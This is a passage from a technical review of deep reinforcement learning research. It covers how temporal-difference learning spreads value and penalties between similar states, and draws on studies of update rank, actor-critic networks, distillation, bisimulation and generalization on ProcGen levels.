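With a hand-made description that moved the corridors of the S-shaped map apart, TD reproduced the jumps at the walls and its error fell sharply, but making that description required knowing where the walls were. The researchers also trained two descriptions from the trajectories alone. One came from learning to predict how many steps separated two states, and the other from learning successor features, here the agent's average discounted future position. Both reduced the error, though by less than the hand-made version. The successor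 features had to be learned from Monte Carlo targets, because learning them by TD would have brought the leakage back. The researchers don't claim that either method extends to complex inputs such as images.

The same problem appears in recent work on agents that learn to reach many different goals. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a standard network assigned high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a maze wall. An architecture designed to represent travel distances reduced this error under the same learning objective. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) used a two-room test to compare pairs of states that were equally far apart in space. A network trained to predict travel time predicted 24% longer times for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same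 room, but the ordinary distance between the network's internal descriptions of the states was 4% smaller across the wall. Planning with the predicted travel time reached 98% of goals, compared with 26% for the ordinary distance.

More accurate distances don't always improve behaviour. *ChronoSRL* (2026) found that its agent's distance estimates partly reflected the straight-line distance through a wall when training left out the terms that tie distance to time. But the agent's policy acts on other predictions, so errors in distance don't necessarily affect its choices. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave agents an exact description of each goal in terms of travel times, which made little difference to their control.

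### Bootstrapping less

Another approach is to rely on the agent's estimates less often. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) analyses targets that include h actual rewards before the next estimate. This reduces the factor by which errors can accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ), or from 100 to about 20 when γ = 0.99 and h = 5. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found large accumulated errors in one-step Q-learning on a task with 512 states in sequence, and larger networks helped little or not at all. But *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that network size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. That study measured whether agents could combine fragments of experience into new routes, so it doesn't show that larger networks stop errors from accumulating over long sequences.

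Replacing bootstrapping with Monte Carlo returns requires more data, because the returns vary a lot. Penedones and colleagues (2019) developed a method that chooses between TD and Monte Carlo estimates for each state. They trained three networks on Monte Carlo returns and calculated a 95% interval from the spread of the networks' predictions. The method used the TD target if it fell inside the interval and the interval's midpoint otherwise. In most of the two-dimensional maps, Monte Carlo was more accurate than TD with many training episodes and less accurate with few. The adaptive method stayed close to the better of the two and greatly reduced the error in the maps where TD leaked most.

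On four Atari games, however, TD did well with every amount of data tested, while a single Monte Carlo network struggled. The adaptive method performed much like TD, possibly because its intervals were so wide that they rarely excluded a TD target. A check of this kind may therefore miss many leaked values in agents that learn from images.

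## How training widens or narrows the spread of value

Bootstrapping carries errors from one state to another. Over many updates, it also changes a finite network's hidden units, which changes the kernel that determines how far the next penalty spreads.

Training can narrow the spread of value between similar states. For example, a hidden unit may at first respond equally to red lava and a harmless red door, lowering the value of both. Each lava update strengthens the unit's response to lava, and each door update weakens its response to the door. The unit may eventually stop responding to the door, after which lava penalties no longer lower the door's value through that unit. Training can also widen the spread. If many states have similar value targets, one unit can serve them all, and an update for any of them changes the value of the rest.

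Bengio and colleagues (2020) and Lyle and colleagues (2022) found that TD learning mostly leads networks to generalize less between states. Newer work only partly confirms this.

### Interference in TD and supervised learning

Bengio and colleagues used two collections of labelled images, one of house numbers and one of animals and vehicles, to compare the kernels that TD and supervised learning produce from the same data. A classifier saw the whole image. A reinforcement-learning agent started with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre, and could either move the window to reveal more of the image or name one of ten classes. The episode ended with a correct answer or after 20 steps. Some agents learned by a variant of DQN and others by REINFORCE, a pure policy-gradient method. Each image served as its own small environment, so images held back from training gave a clean test of generalisation.

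The researchers varied the size of the networks and the number of training images, and compared each network's kernel with its generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. With enough training data, the TD agents with the smallest kernels, whose updates spread least, had the largest gaps. Classifiers showed the opposite relation. Two ordinary regression tasks gave mixed results, and the policy-gradient agents mostly showed no strong relation.

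The pattern for TD is weaker than this suggests. Across runs pooled from all training set sizes, the correlation was above 0.9 for the classifiers, but for the TD agents it was negative and too small to show a clear trend. The number of training images explained nearly all the variation in the gap. These are also correlations, so they don't show that enlarging an agent's kernel would make it generalize better.

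A second experiment tested the effect of the targets more directly. On three Atari games, Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one stored state and measured how the error changed at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the targets came from an already trained agent, the update also reduced the error for about ten steps on either side. With Q-learning, the reduction at neighbouring states was less than a tenth as large and disappeared within fewer steps. With two of the optimizers, the error at those states rose slightly. Updates could evidently spread between neighbouring frames, but they did so much less when the targets came from the network's own changing estimates.

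They then used TD(λ) to vary how much the targets relied on bootstrapping. Its target is a weighted average of targets that include one actual reward before the estimate, two, three, and so on. At λ = 0 this is the one-step update, TD(0), and as λ approaches 1 it approaches Monte Carlo learning. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the gradients at neighbouring states became more alike as λ increased, and at high λ each update also improved the estimates at those states more than a Q-learning update did.

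One possible explanation is the signs of the TD errors. Suppose a row of states brings no rewards, γ is 1, and the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. Each estimate is 1 below the next, so every TD error is +1, and an update that raises one value also improves its neighbours if it spreads to them. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and an update that spreads to the whole row improves half of the values and worsens the other half. Bootstrapped estimates can easily fluctuate like this because they change whenever the network changes. Bengio and colleagues' analysis suggests that when two similar states have errors of opposite sign, further training shrinks the kernel between them. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents that combined a large kernel with frequent changes of sign scored much worse. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand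 the mechanism.

### Why TD learns sharp differences first

Lyle and colleagues traced the problem to the order in which TD learns the parts of a value function. Their analysis starts with a fixed policy and values stored in a table. Under mild conditions, any set of values is a sum of patterns called eigenvectors. Replacing each state's entry in an eigenvector with the average entry of the states that follow it multiplies the whole pattern by a number μ, its eigenvalue. A pattern with μ near 1 is smooth, meaning it barely changes from one step to the next, while a pattern with μ = −1 flips its sign at every step.

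In Monte Carlo learning, the error in every pattern shrinks at the same rate, as exp(−t), where t is training time. In TD learning it shrinks as

exp(−t(1 − γμ))

With γ = 0.99, the exponent is −0.01t for the smoothest pattern and −1.99t for the most jagged, so TD learns the jagged one 199 times as fast.

Suppose, to illustrate the effect, that an agent alternates between two cells, A and B, and receives −1 each time it enters B. With γ = 0.9, the true values are −5.26 for A, where the penalty is one step away, and −4.74 for B. The smooth part of these values is their average, −5, and the jagged part is the difference between them. If both value estimates start at zero, the agent learns the two parts as follows.

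| Training time t | Average, TD | Difference, TD | Both, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 85% | 63% |
| 2 | 18% | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

TD soon learns almost all of the difference between the cells, but takes much longer to learn that both are bad. This is because the TD error compares each estimate with the next one, so a mistake that both cells share largely cancels out. At the start, the average is wrong by 5 and each cell's distance from the average is wrong by only 0.26, yet both mistakes contribute equally to the TD errors.

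In a network, this order of learning hinders generalization. A smooth kernel generalizes broad patterns well to new states, but in TD learning those patterns appear late in the targets. Lyle and colleagues demonstrated this with a fixed kernel on randomly generated environments. Training on more states improved predictions for the remaining states when the targets included many actual rewards, but not when they included only a few, because those targets contained too little information about the broad pattern.

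The early targets can also have a lasting effect on the network's features. In another test, the researchers trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on the values for a simple task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. These networks interpolated badly between the training states, even though their final targets were the task's ordinary values. The researchers argue that a network that has to fit jagged targets early on develops features that keep states apart. The rates above are proved, but this last claim depends on an approximate analysis and experiments.

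### Update rank

Lyle and colleagues introduced the update rank to measure sharing in full-sized agents. They sample k transitions from the agent's replay memory. For each transition, they start from the current network, update it once on that transition alone, and record how much the value of every sampled state changes. This gives a k-by-k matrix with one row per update. They use the agent's real optimizer, whose effects the simple kernel formula leaves out.

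If the agent stores its values in a table, each update changes only the value of its own state, and the matrix has rank k. If all values depend on a single weight, every update changes them in the same pattern, and the rank is 1. In a real network the rows are almost never exact multiples of one another, so the researchers count only the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each independent direction, that are larger than a tenth of the largest.

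Suppose two states have equal TD errors, and each has a kernel of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. The singular values are then proportional to 1.9 and 0.1. The smaller one falls below the threshold of 0.19, so the update rank is 1. If the kernel between the states is 0.5 instead, the singular values are proportional to 1.5 and 0.5, and the rank is 2. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* notes that the kernel matrix of a large, randomly initialized network has full rank with probability 1. This is compatible with a low update rank because full rank also counts directions too weak to pass the threshold. A new network can therefore have full rank and still share most of each update between states.

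Update rank measures the amount of sharing between states, but not which states share or whether the sharing helps. It also depends on the TD errors, so a table in which one state has an error of −1 and all others have −0.05 would get an update rank of 1, although its states share nothing.

DQNs trained on Atari games started with a low update rank, which rose considerably within the first 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, their update matrices came to resemble those of a tabular learner, and updates spread less between states than in a network with random weights. Agents trained without reward kept a low rank throughout. This supports the explanation based on targets, because bootstrapping alone did not raise the rank without rewards to create sharp differences in value.

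### Actors and critics

Policy-gradient methods don't fit bootstrapped values directly, so their networks might share more between states. Lyle and colleagues tested this on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels, using ten training levels per game. They compared two actor-critic methods. The version of PPO they used has one network whose features serve both the actor and the critic, while DAAC gives each its own network. For an actor, the update matrix records changes in action probabilities instead of values.

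DAAC's critic, which learned only from TD errors, had the highest update rank in every game early in training, and often until the end. The actors had the lowest ranks early on. In three games, *bigfish*, *heist* and *miner*, removing the critic's influence from the actor's features considerably lowered the actor's early rank. In some cases the actors overtook DAAC's critic later in training, so the difference between the two kinds of learning doesn't always last. Comparing actors with critics is also less exact than comparing two critics, because actors are measured by changes in probability and critics by changes in value.

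These results suggest that when an agent is penalized, avoidance could spread further in the actor than low value spreads in the critic. An agent with a separate actor might avoid a new kind of pool even though its critic gives the pool an ordinary value. Someone who looked only at the critic would then underestimate how far the aversion had spread.

### Copying an agent into a fresh network

If the damage comes from fitting changing targets early in training, distillation should avoid it, because it trains a new network only on what the finished agent learned. Lyle and colleagues trained new networks on data from finished Atari agents, some to reproduce the agent's values and others to predict its actions. Both kinds of copy were more likely than the original to choose the same action when the researchers added noise to an image or blended two images. The copies that predicted actions were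 the most robust, and in three of four games they matched or nearly matched the original's score.

The networks that learned values started with a much lower update rank than the original agent, but their rank rose during training. The rank stayed lowest when the network learned only how much better or worse each action was than the average action in the same state. This suggests that the relative values of actions vary more smoothly between states than their full values do.

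On ProcGen, Lyle and colleagues distilled finished PPO policies and tested the copies on new levels. The benefit varied a lot between games. The copies did clearly better than the originals in five, including *bigfish* and *climber*, and about as well or better in the rest. Lyle and colleagues credit this to the absence of TD updates and to fixed targets. The experiment changes both at once and also gives the network new starting weights, so it can't show how much each contributed.

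Distillation could widen or narrow the spread of an aversion. A new network that learns the value of lava from a trained agent may assign low values to other liquids more readily than the original agent did. But it also learns the values of the safe states in the data, and if these include puddles and red doors, they limit the spread.

### Early and late penalties

After long TD training, an agent's aversions may therefore spread less to similar states than its architecture would lead us to expect. In the infinite-width example, the acid pool lost 64% as much value as lava, but that figure applies to a network with random weights. If training has since shrunk the kernel between the two, a new penalty for lava will lower the pool's value by less. None of the experiments described here measured this effect for a hazard, so its size is unknown.

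The timing of the penalty should then matter. If an agent falls into lava in its first few episodes, the kernel is still close to its initial form, and the update lowers the value of many unvisited states. If the agent first falls in after millions of frames, the kernel is narrower and the same update affects fewer of them. Later narrowing doesn't automatically restore the values that an early penalty lowered. An unvisited state's value changes only through updates at other states, so once the kernel between it and the training states is small, little can raise that value again. The same agent can therefore have a broad aversion from early training and narrow ones from later on.

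Hazards may contribute to the narrowing. A lava cell surrounded by safe floor creates a large difference in value over a single step, and TD fits this kind of pattern first. An environment full of such cells should push a network towards distinguishing between similar states. A penalty that applies evenly across a region should do so less.

### Looking alike and leading to the same outcomes

Which states share value matters more than how much they share. A network that starts from random weights treats states as similar when their inputs are similar. Lyle and colleagues distinguish this similarity from closeness in time, using the example of a door between two video game levels. The frames before and after the door look different but are one step apart.

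For a penalty to generalize correctly, the states that share it need to have the same consequences. The strictest version of this idea is bisimulation. Divide the states into groups such that, for any two states s and t in the same group, every action a and every group C,

R(s,a) = R(t,a) and P(C | s,a) = P(C | t,a)

R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P(C | s,a) is the probability that the action leads to a state in group C. Two states are bisimilar if the states can be divided into groups so that these two are in the same group, and all states within a group have the same R(s,a) and P(C | s,a) for every action a and every group C.

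A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no condition into a distance. When each action has only one possible result, a common version is

d(s,t) = max over a of [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γd(s_a, t_a) ]

where s_a and t_a are the states that follow action a. With this definition, the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than their distance.

Suppose an agent stands in front of lava, an acid pool or a puddle. Stepping back ends the episode with a reward of 0. Stepping forward also ends it, with a reward of −1 for lava or acid and 0 for the puddle. The positions in front of lava and acid are bisimilar, meaning the distance between them is 0, even if one liquid is red and the other green. The distance between the positions in front of acid and the puddle is 1, even if the liquids look almost the same. One step further back, where moving forward only brings the agent to the edge,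 the distance between the acid and puddle positions is 0.9 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

A network that reflected these distances would spread a penalty from lava to acid but not to the puddle. In *Learning What to Attend to*, Albers (2020) examined how closely DQNs come to this on small grid tasks by comparing the distances between states inside the network with their bisimulation distances. The match depended on several factors, and no network reproduced the bisimulation distances exactly. Her results suggest that a closer match during training may make learning faster and more consistent, and that a closer match at the end of training may improve generalization.

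Bisimulation separates some states that a critic or an actor could merge. If lava is to the agent's left in one state and to its right in another, the two states can have the same value, so a critic can treat them as identical. Moving left is fatal in only one of them, so they are not bisimilar, and an actor has to distinguish them. But an actor can merge states with very different values if the same action is best in both.

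*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects parts. The ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", whatever the parts look like. The critic needs more information, because the value also depends on which parts are still to come.

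Garcin and colleagues measured how much information the features of trained ProcGen agents contained when the actor and critic had separate networks and when they shared one. Compared with the shared network's features, the separate critic's contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor's contained 20% less. They also prove an upper limit on the actor's generalization gap that falls as the actor's features contain less information about the training level. The features of both separate networks contained more information about the value of the current state than the shared network's did, 41% more for the critic and 37% more for the actor, so separating the networks does not remove the actor's information about danger.

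Garcin and colleagues' result agrees with the earlier finding that critics are more specific than actors, but it points to a different cause. Lyle and colleagues attribute this specificity to the order in which TD learns. Garcin and colleagues argue that a critic needs details of the level to predict values correctly, however it learns. If so, distillation might reduce a critic's specificity less than the 2022 results imply.

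### Larger value networks

The 2020 and 2022 experiments also left open whether keeping the values of similar states apart is a fault in large networks. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated movement tasks, using value networks with 256 to 4,096 units per layer. They measured the TD error on the training data and on held-out transitions. Wider networks had lower errors on both. In narrow networks, larger training batches lowered the training error but could raise the error on held-out transitions, which the researchers call TD-overfitting.

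Their explanation is that a small network uses the same features for states that have little in common, so a precise update for some of them changes the estimates for others, and those estimates then become targets. This happens less in a larger network, which can keep its predictions separate. To test whether the targets were responsible, the researchers trained a second network on the main network's targets without letting it influence them. Even a much larger second network had a high error on the held-back transitions when the main network was small, but smaller second networks did well when the main network was large.

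Bengio and colleagues had also found that larger networks share less under TD, but in their experiments low sharing was associated with poor generalization. Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. Fu and colleagues tested on held-back transitions from the same task and distribution as the training data, where the main danger is that updates interfere with one another. On new images or levels, the agent also needs its updates to reach states it has never seen. In addition, a low TD error shows only that the value estimates are consistent with one another. In the chain of states with a false penalty at one end, the leaked values beyond the boundary are perfectly consistent but still wrong.

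Both network designs in this experiment include normalization, which keeps activations within a fixed range. As a result, how much learned value spreads between two states depends less on how large their activations are and more on how closely their activation patterns match. Since Fu and colleagues varied only the width, their results don't show how much normalization changes the spread.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reproduced the finding that larger batches often fail to help TD or make it worse. Its results also limit the lesson from TD(λ). On five tasks, one-step TD never succeeded. Agents trained on targets with four actual rewards had an average success rate of 38.4%, but with 64 rewards the rate fell to 6.1%. The agents learned from stored data, and a long series of stored rewards reflects the behaviour that produced the data, which may be worse than the agent's current policy.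 Bootstrapping less can therefore make the targets smoother but less accurate.

### Long training on changing tasks

When the task keeps changing, the spread of updates can grow instead of shrinking. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that train on a sequence of tasks. Such agents often lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. As plasticity declined, the rank of the kernel matrix gradually fell and churn in states outside the training batch increased. Lyle (2022) had earlier described a closely related effect, capacity loss, in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*.

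As the rank falls, updates for different states increasingly push the network in the same few directions. A penalty in the latest task could then lower the values of states that neither look like the state where the agent received it nor lead to similar outcomes.

This is the reverse of what Lyle and colleagues observed on Atari, where the update rank rose. The two measures are related, but the update rank also depends on the TD errors and the optimizer. The training differed too, since one study used single games and the other used changing tasks. But TD itself may either narrow or widen the spread. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2021 work that explained a falling rank of the network's features as a direct result of TD learning. The older finding that TD narrows the spread therefore still holds for the agents studied, and newer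 evidence supports the comparison of actors and critics, but the finding isn't a general law.

Some current methods deliberately narrow this spread. Tang and Berseth describe how churn in the values and churn in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates, and propose a way to reduce both. Tang and colleagues extend the method to sequences of tasks, where it helped prevent the fall in rank and improved learning in four groups of environments, including ProcGen. With this method, each penalty should spread less to states outside the batch, whether or not those states are dangerous.

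Rank also depends on what the agent sees. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the rank of the kernel matrix across several sequences of tasks. PPO lost rank on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. But the rank of every method there also changed with the size of the room, because a random walk in a larger room passes through fewer distinct views. In a simulated running environment, rank depended mostly on the current task. A version of PPO that resets inactive units kept nearly all its units active but still lost rank on MiniGrid and on two control tasks in which the effects of the actions were reversed.

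## Evidence from transfer and procedurally generated environments

The kernel and the update rank describe how updates spread inside a network, but not how much of what an agent has learned remains useful when its task changes or it enters a new level. Transfer experiments move the goal within a familiar environment and measure how quickly the agent adapts. Tests on procedurally generated games keep the same goal but place the agent in levels it has never seen.

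### Moving the goal in a maze

A group at the University of Alberta tested transfer with DQN agents in a small maze. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) describe 25,950 combinations of agent and task in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Miahi's thesis on the same project, *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds one more training method and reports results for 28,545 combinations.

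The maze is a 15 by 15 grid in which the agent can occupy 173 cells. The agent's input is a small colour image that shows its position but not the goal. The agent starts in a random cell and has 100 steps to reach the goal. The reward is +1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

The researchers first trained each agent on one goal until it had completed 100 episodes in a row within the time limit. They then froze the layers that turn the image into features, replaced the layers that compute values from those features with random ones, and trained the new layers on another goal for 100,000 steps. They repeated this for all 173 goal positions, including the original one, and compared the results with a DQN that learned each task from scratch. If the agent learned more slowly with the frozen features than the DQN did from scratch, the earlier training had done harm.

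This design discards the values that the agent learned for the first goal. Miahi explains that the old values could have interfered with learning, especially on less similar tasks. The experiment therefore measures whether features shaped by one set of values also suit another, but it doesn't directly measure how far value spreads. Those features help determine the kernel, so they also affect which states lose value after a later penalty.

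To rank the tasks by similarity, the researchers compared the routes that the best policy takes to each goal. Let ψ(s,s') be the expected number of visits to s' on the way from s, with later visits discounted. The similarity of two tasks is

Σ ψ₁(s,s')ψ₂(s,s')

summed over all pairs of cells. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best route from A runs through B to C in one task and through B to D in the other. The shared cells contribute 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 to the sum, compared with 2.47 if the routes were identical. This measure takes walls into account, so a goal just behind a wall can count as very different even though it is close in a straight line.

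### Where transfer helped and where it did harm

The researchers compared two types of unit in the last feature layer. The standard type, ReLU, outputs 0 when its total input is negative. The other, the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), divides the range of each total input into 20 bins and activates only the feature for the bin that input falls in and sometimes those for neighbouring bins. The ReLU layer had 32 features, while the FTA layer had 640, few of which were active at once. During the first stage, most agents also learned to predict something extra, such as the next state, their own coordinates or the values for other goals.

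Averaged over all goals, ReLU features trained without an extra task scored 0.88 times as much as learning from scratch. The most helpful extra task, learning values for five additional goals in the four corners and the centre of the maze, raised this to 1.26. The agent had therefore already used these features for several value functions. Compared with an FTA network that learned from scratch, FTA features scored 1.04 times as much without an extra task and 1.09 times as much with the one chosen as best.

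These averages combine similar and dissimilar goals. On the goals most similar to the original, many ReLU features did very well, and better than FTA features. On dissimilar goals, many ReLU features fell far below the scratch baseline, almost to the level of an agent that fed the raw image straight into its value layers. FTA features scored nearly the same across the whole range of similarity. A ReLU layer with 640 features dropped about as much as the smaller one, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the difference.

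ReLU features transferred even worse when the new value function was linear, scoring 0.42 times the baseline without an extra task and 0.71 times with one. With a linear value function, the frozen features completely determine how each update spreads to other states, while a network with hidden layers can recombine them. The results suggest that the old features still contained useful information, but spread updates to the wrong states for the new goal.

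### Six properties of the features

Wang and colleagues measured six properties of each set of features on 1,000 transitions collected by a random policy. The table shows how these properties relate to transfer. Each level is relative to other features that use the same type of unit.

| Property | When it is high | Level in the features that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change little relative to the distance between features | High |
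| Dynamics awareness | Successive states have more similar features than random pairs | Medium to high |
| Diversity | States with similar values still have distinct features | Medium to high |
| Orthogonality | The feature vectors of different states overlap little | Medium |
| Sparsity | Few features are active in each state | Medium |
| Non-interference | Updates rarely increase TD errors in other states | No clear relation |

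The best features were generally not at the extreme of any property. Miahi's thesis differs slightly from the paper in describing the best features' orthogonality as low, but it also reports that transfer dropped sharply when orthogonality approached zero and that too much complexity reduction hurt transfer. Features that make values almost trivial to compute have probably overfitted to the original goal.

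Feature diversity may help explain why transfer did harm. Suppose two cells at opposite ends of the maze are both ten steps from the original goal. They have the same value, so training on that goal does little to make the network distinguish them. If the network gives them similar features and the new goal lies next to one of them, raising that cell's value will also raise the other's. A penalty near one cell would lower the value of both. Aversion could therefore spread between states because they were once equally far from a reward, even if they neither look alike nor lead to the same place. The Alberta experiments contained no penalties, so they don't directly test whether aversion spreads this way. But even the least diverse FTA features were more diverse than any ReLU features, which fits FTA's steadier transfer.

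Non-interference, the measure closest to the spread of value, was the least informative because it was high for all features. Miahi attributes this to the small number of states and the large replay memory. An agent that can keep training on stored experiences from all 173 cells is unlikely to forget their values.

Most of this evidence is correlational, since each extra task changes several properties at once. Miahi designed two training losses that directly increased some of the properties. One targeted dynamics awareness and orthogonality, and the other targeted complexity reduction and orthogonality. Representations trained with either loss transferred about as well as those from the best existing methods. This supports the idea that the properties matter for transfer, though Miahi tested the losses only in the same maze.

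Wang and colleagues also tested transfer between different modes of three Atari games, *Freeway*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. They trained Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, for 200 million frames on the default mode, froze its features and let it learn new values for 10 million frames on each of the other modes. The features generally led to better results than learning from scratch, even in modes of *Freeway* with trucks and faster, heavier traffic. Complexity reduction was again high, but dynamics awareness fell during training in two of the three games, so good transfer doesn't always require it. The *Freeway* result shows that features learned from cars can also be useful for trucks, but not that low value spreads from cars to trucks, because the agent learned the values for the new mode from the beginning.

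### How many levels an agent needs

In an ordinary video game benchmark, agents are trained and tested on the same levels, so they can score well by memorizing them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to separate memorization from generalization. An algorithm generates each CoinRun level from a number called a seed. The agent starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right.

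In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent loses only the coin it would otherwise have collected. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a coin 300 steps away is worth about 0.74 of its full reward, and a collision reduces this to zero. Agents therefore learn to avoid obstacles without ever receiving a negative reward.

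Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, where almost every episode was a new level. They then tested the agents on new levels without further training. They compared a standard network of three convolutional layers, the type commonly used for images, with a deeper network. The table shows the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

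| Training levels | Standard network, training levels | Standard network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to reduce the generalization gap to about 2 percentage points, and the standard network needed 16,000. Collisions and timeouts both count as failures in these figures, so they don't show how often the agents failed to avoid an obstacle.

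The number of training levels agents need to generalize also depends on the task. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins and moving monsters, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the gap closed at around 25,600 training levels. In randomly generated mazes without hazards, the gap was still about 6 percentage points with 32,000 training mazes and disappeared only at 128,000. The agents in both environments had a form of memory, which may have made generalization harder.

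Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on only 500 CoinRun levels and found that weight penalties, randomly disabled units, masked parts of the image and batch normalization all improved performance on new levels. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these methods alone. Random actions take the agent into parts of a level that its usual route would miss, so it can't rely as easily on a memorized sequence of moves.

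CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in ProcGen, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. ProcGen's algorithms vary the layout, the images, and when and where objects appear. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test. Agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. They are then tested on levels drawn from the full range the game can generate. Judging by the CoinRun results, 200 levels are far too few to close the gap between training and test performance, so methods can still differ widely in how much they narrow it. PPO has a significant gap in all 16 games.

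### Accurate values and level-specific detail

An agent needs different information to predict a value than to choose an action. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of the ProcGen game *Ninja*. Their opening screens show the same objects in the same places, against a black background in one and a blue background in the other. The correct action in both is to move right. The only reward is 10 at the end of the level, which a trained agent reaches in 24 steps in the first level and 50 in the second.

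If γ is 0.99, the opening state has a value of about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. Nothing relevant on the screen reveals this difference, because most of the level is out of view. The critic can still predict both values correctly by associating the black background with a high value and the blue one with a low value, but this association doesn't help it predict values on a new level. If the actor uses the same features, the background can also influence its choice of action.

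A background could acquire a low value in the same way. If the agent often dies in one training level with a blue background, the critic can reduce its error by lowering the value of blue screens. That estimate may be accurate for the training level, since the agent gets less reward there, but it would make the critic underestimate the value of safe levels with a blue background.

Raileanu and Fergus looked for signs of this memorization in PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels. With more levels, the agents scored better on new levels, but their value predictions became less accurate. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. More levels give the agent more examples to learn from and make the values harder to memorize, so both changes could occur even if memorized values did no harm.

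More direct evidence comes from value predictions during a single *Ninja* level. The true value rises steadily as the agent approaches the goal. The estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels, including this one, also rose steadily. Since the agent can't see how far away the goal is, it had probably learned to recognize the level. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise steadily, even though it played new levels better.

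Raileanu and Fergus point out that an actor with its own network, separate from the critic's, learns badly even on the training levels, because policy gradients are noisy and often provide little information. Their method, DAAC, therefore also trains the actor's network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than following the current policy. A second version, IDAAC, adds a classifier trained to predict from the actor's features which of two screens came first in an episode. The actor's network is trained to produce features that don't reveal this order, which discourages it from tracking how many steps remain.

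Advantages usually vary less between levels than values do. In the *Ninja* example, waiting for one step lowers the expected return by about 0.08 in the short level and 0.06 in the long one. A fatal collision removes the entire remaining value, which is 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict this reduction precisely, the network again needs information about the level's length. The agent can learn to avoid the collision without predicting the exact reduction, because colliding is the worse choice in both levels. However, learning advantages doesn't remove all level-specific detail from what the agent learns about hazards.

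On new ProcGen levels, DAAC scored 62% higher than PPO on average and IDAAC 64% higher. PPG, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 52% higher than PPO on new levels but did better than DAAC and IDAAC on the training levels. PPG also uses separate actor and critic networks, but it periodically trains the actor's features to predict values. In tests on four games, DAAC did worse when its actor's network learned values instead of advantages, and worse still when the actor and critic shared a network. This supports the claim that value learning can damage the actor's features, though Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge they have no firm theory of why advantages work better.

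Later measurements by Garcin and colleagues support only part of this account. Actors kept separate from the critic contained less information about the training level but more about the value of the current state, so not all value information in an actor comes from memorized levels.

### Stiffness and memorization

Moon, Lee and Song argue in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the critic generalizes badly when it trains on many levels. With a fixed number of training steps, more levels mean fewer examples from each, so the critic may memorize individual states instead of learning what they have in common.

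They measured this with stiffness, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the value loss at two states. If δ is the difference between the target and the current estimate, the gradient of the loss at s is −δ(s)∇V(s). Stiffness can therefore be written in terms of the kernel:

ρ(s,s') = sign(δ(s)δ(s')) × K(s,s') / √(K(s,s)K(s',s'))

Stiffness ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that a small update for one state also reduces the error at the other. In the earlier linear example, lava and the red door have a kernel of 1 with each other and 2 with themselves. After the first lava update, the estimate for lava is still too high and the estimate for the door is too low, so their stiffness is −0.5. Because value spreads easily between them and their errors have opposite signs, an update that reduces one error increases the other.

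Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on four ProcGen games with up to 200 levels and averaged the stiffness over all pairs of states in batches of 16,384. The average fell as the number of levels increased, which they interpret as growing memorization. But the formula also gives a lower average if the errors in different states have opposite signs more often, or if new levels add states that have less in common.

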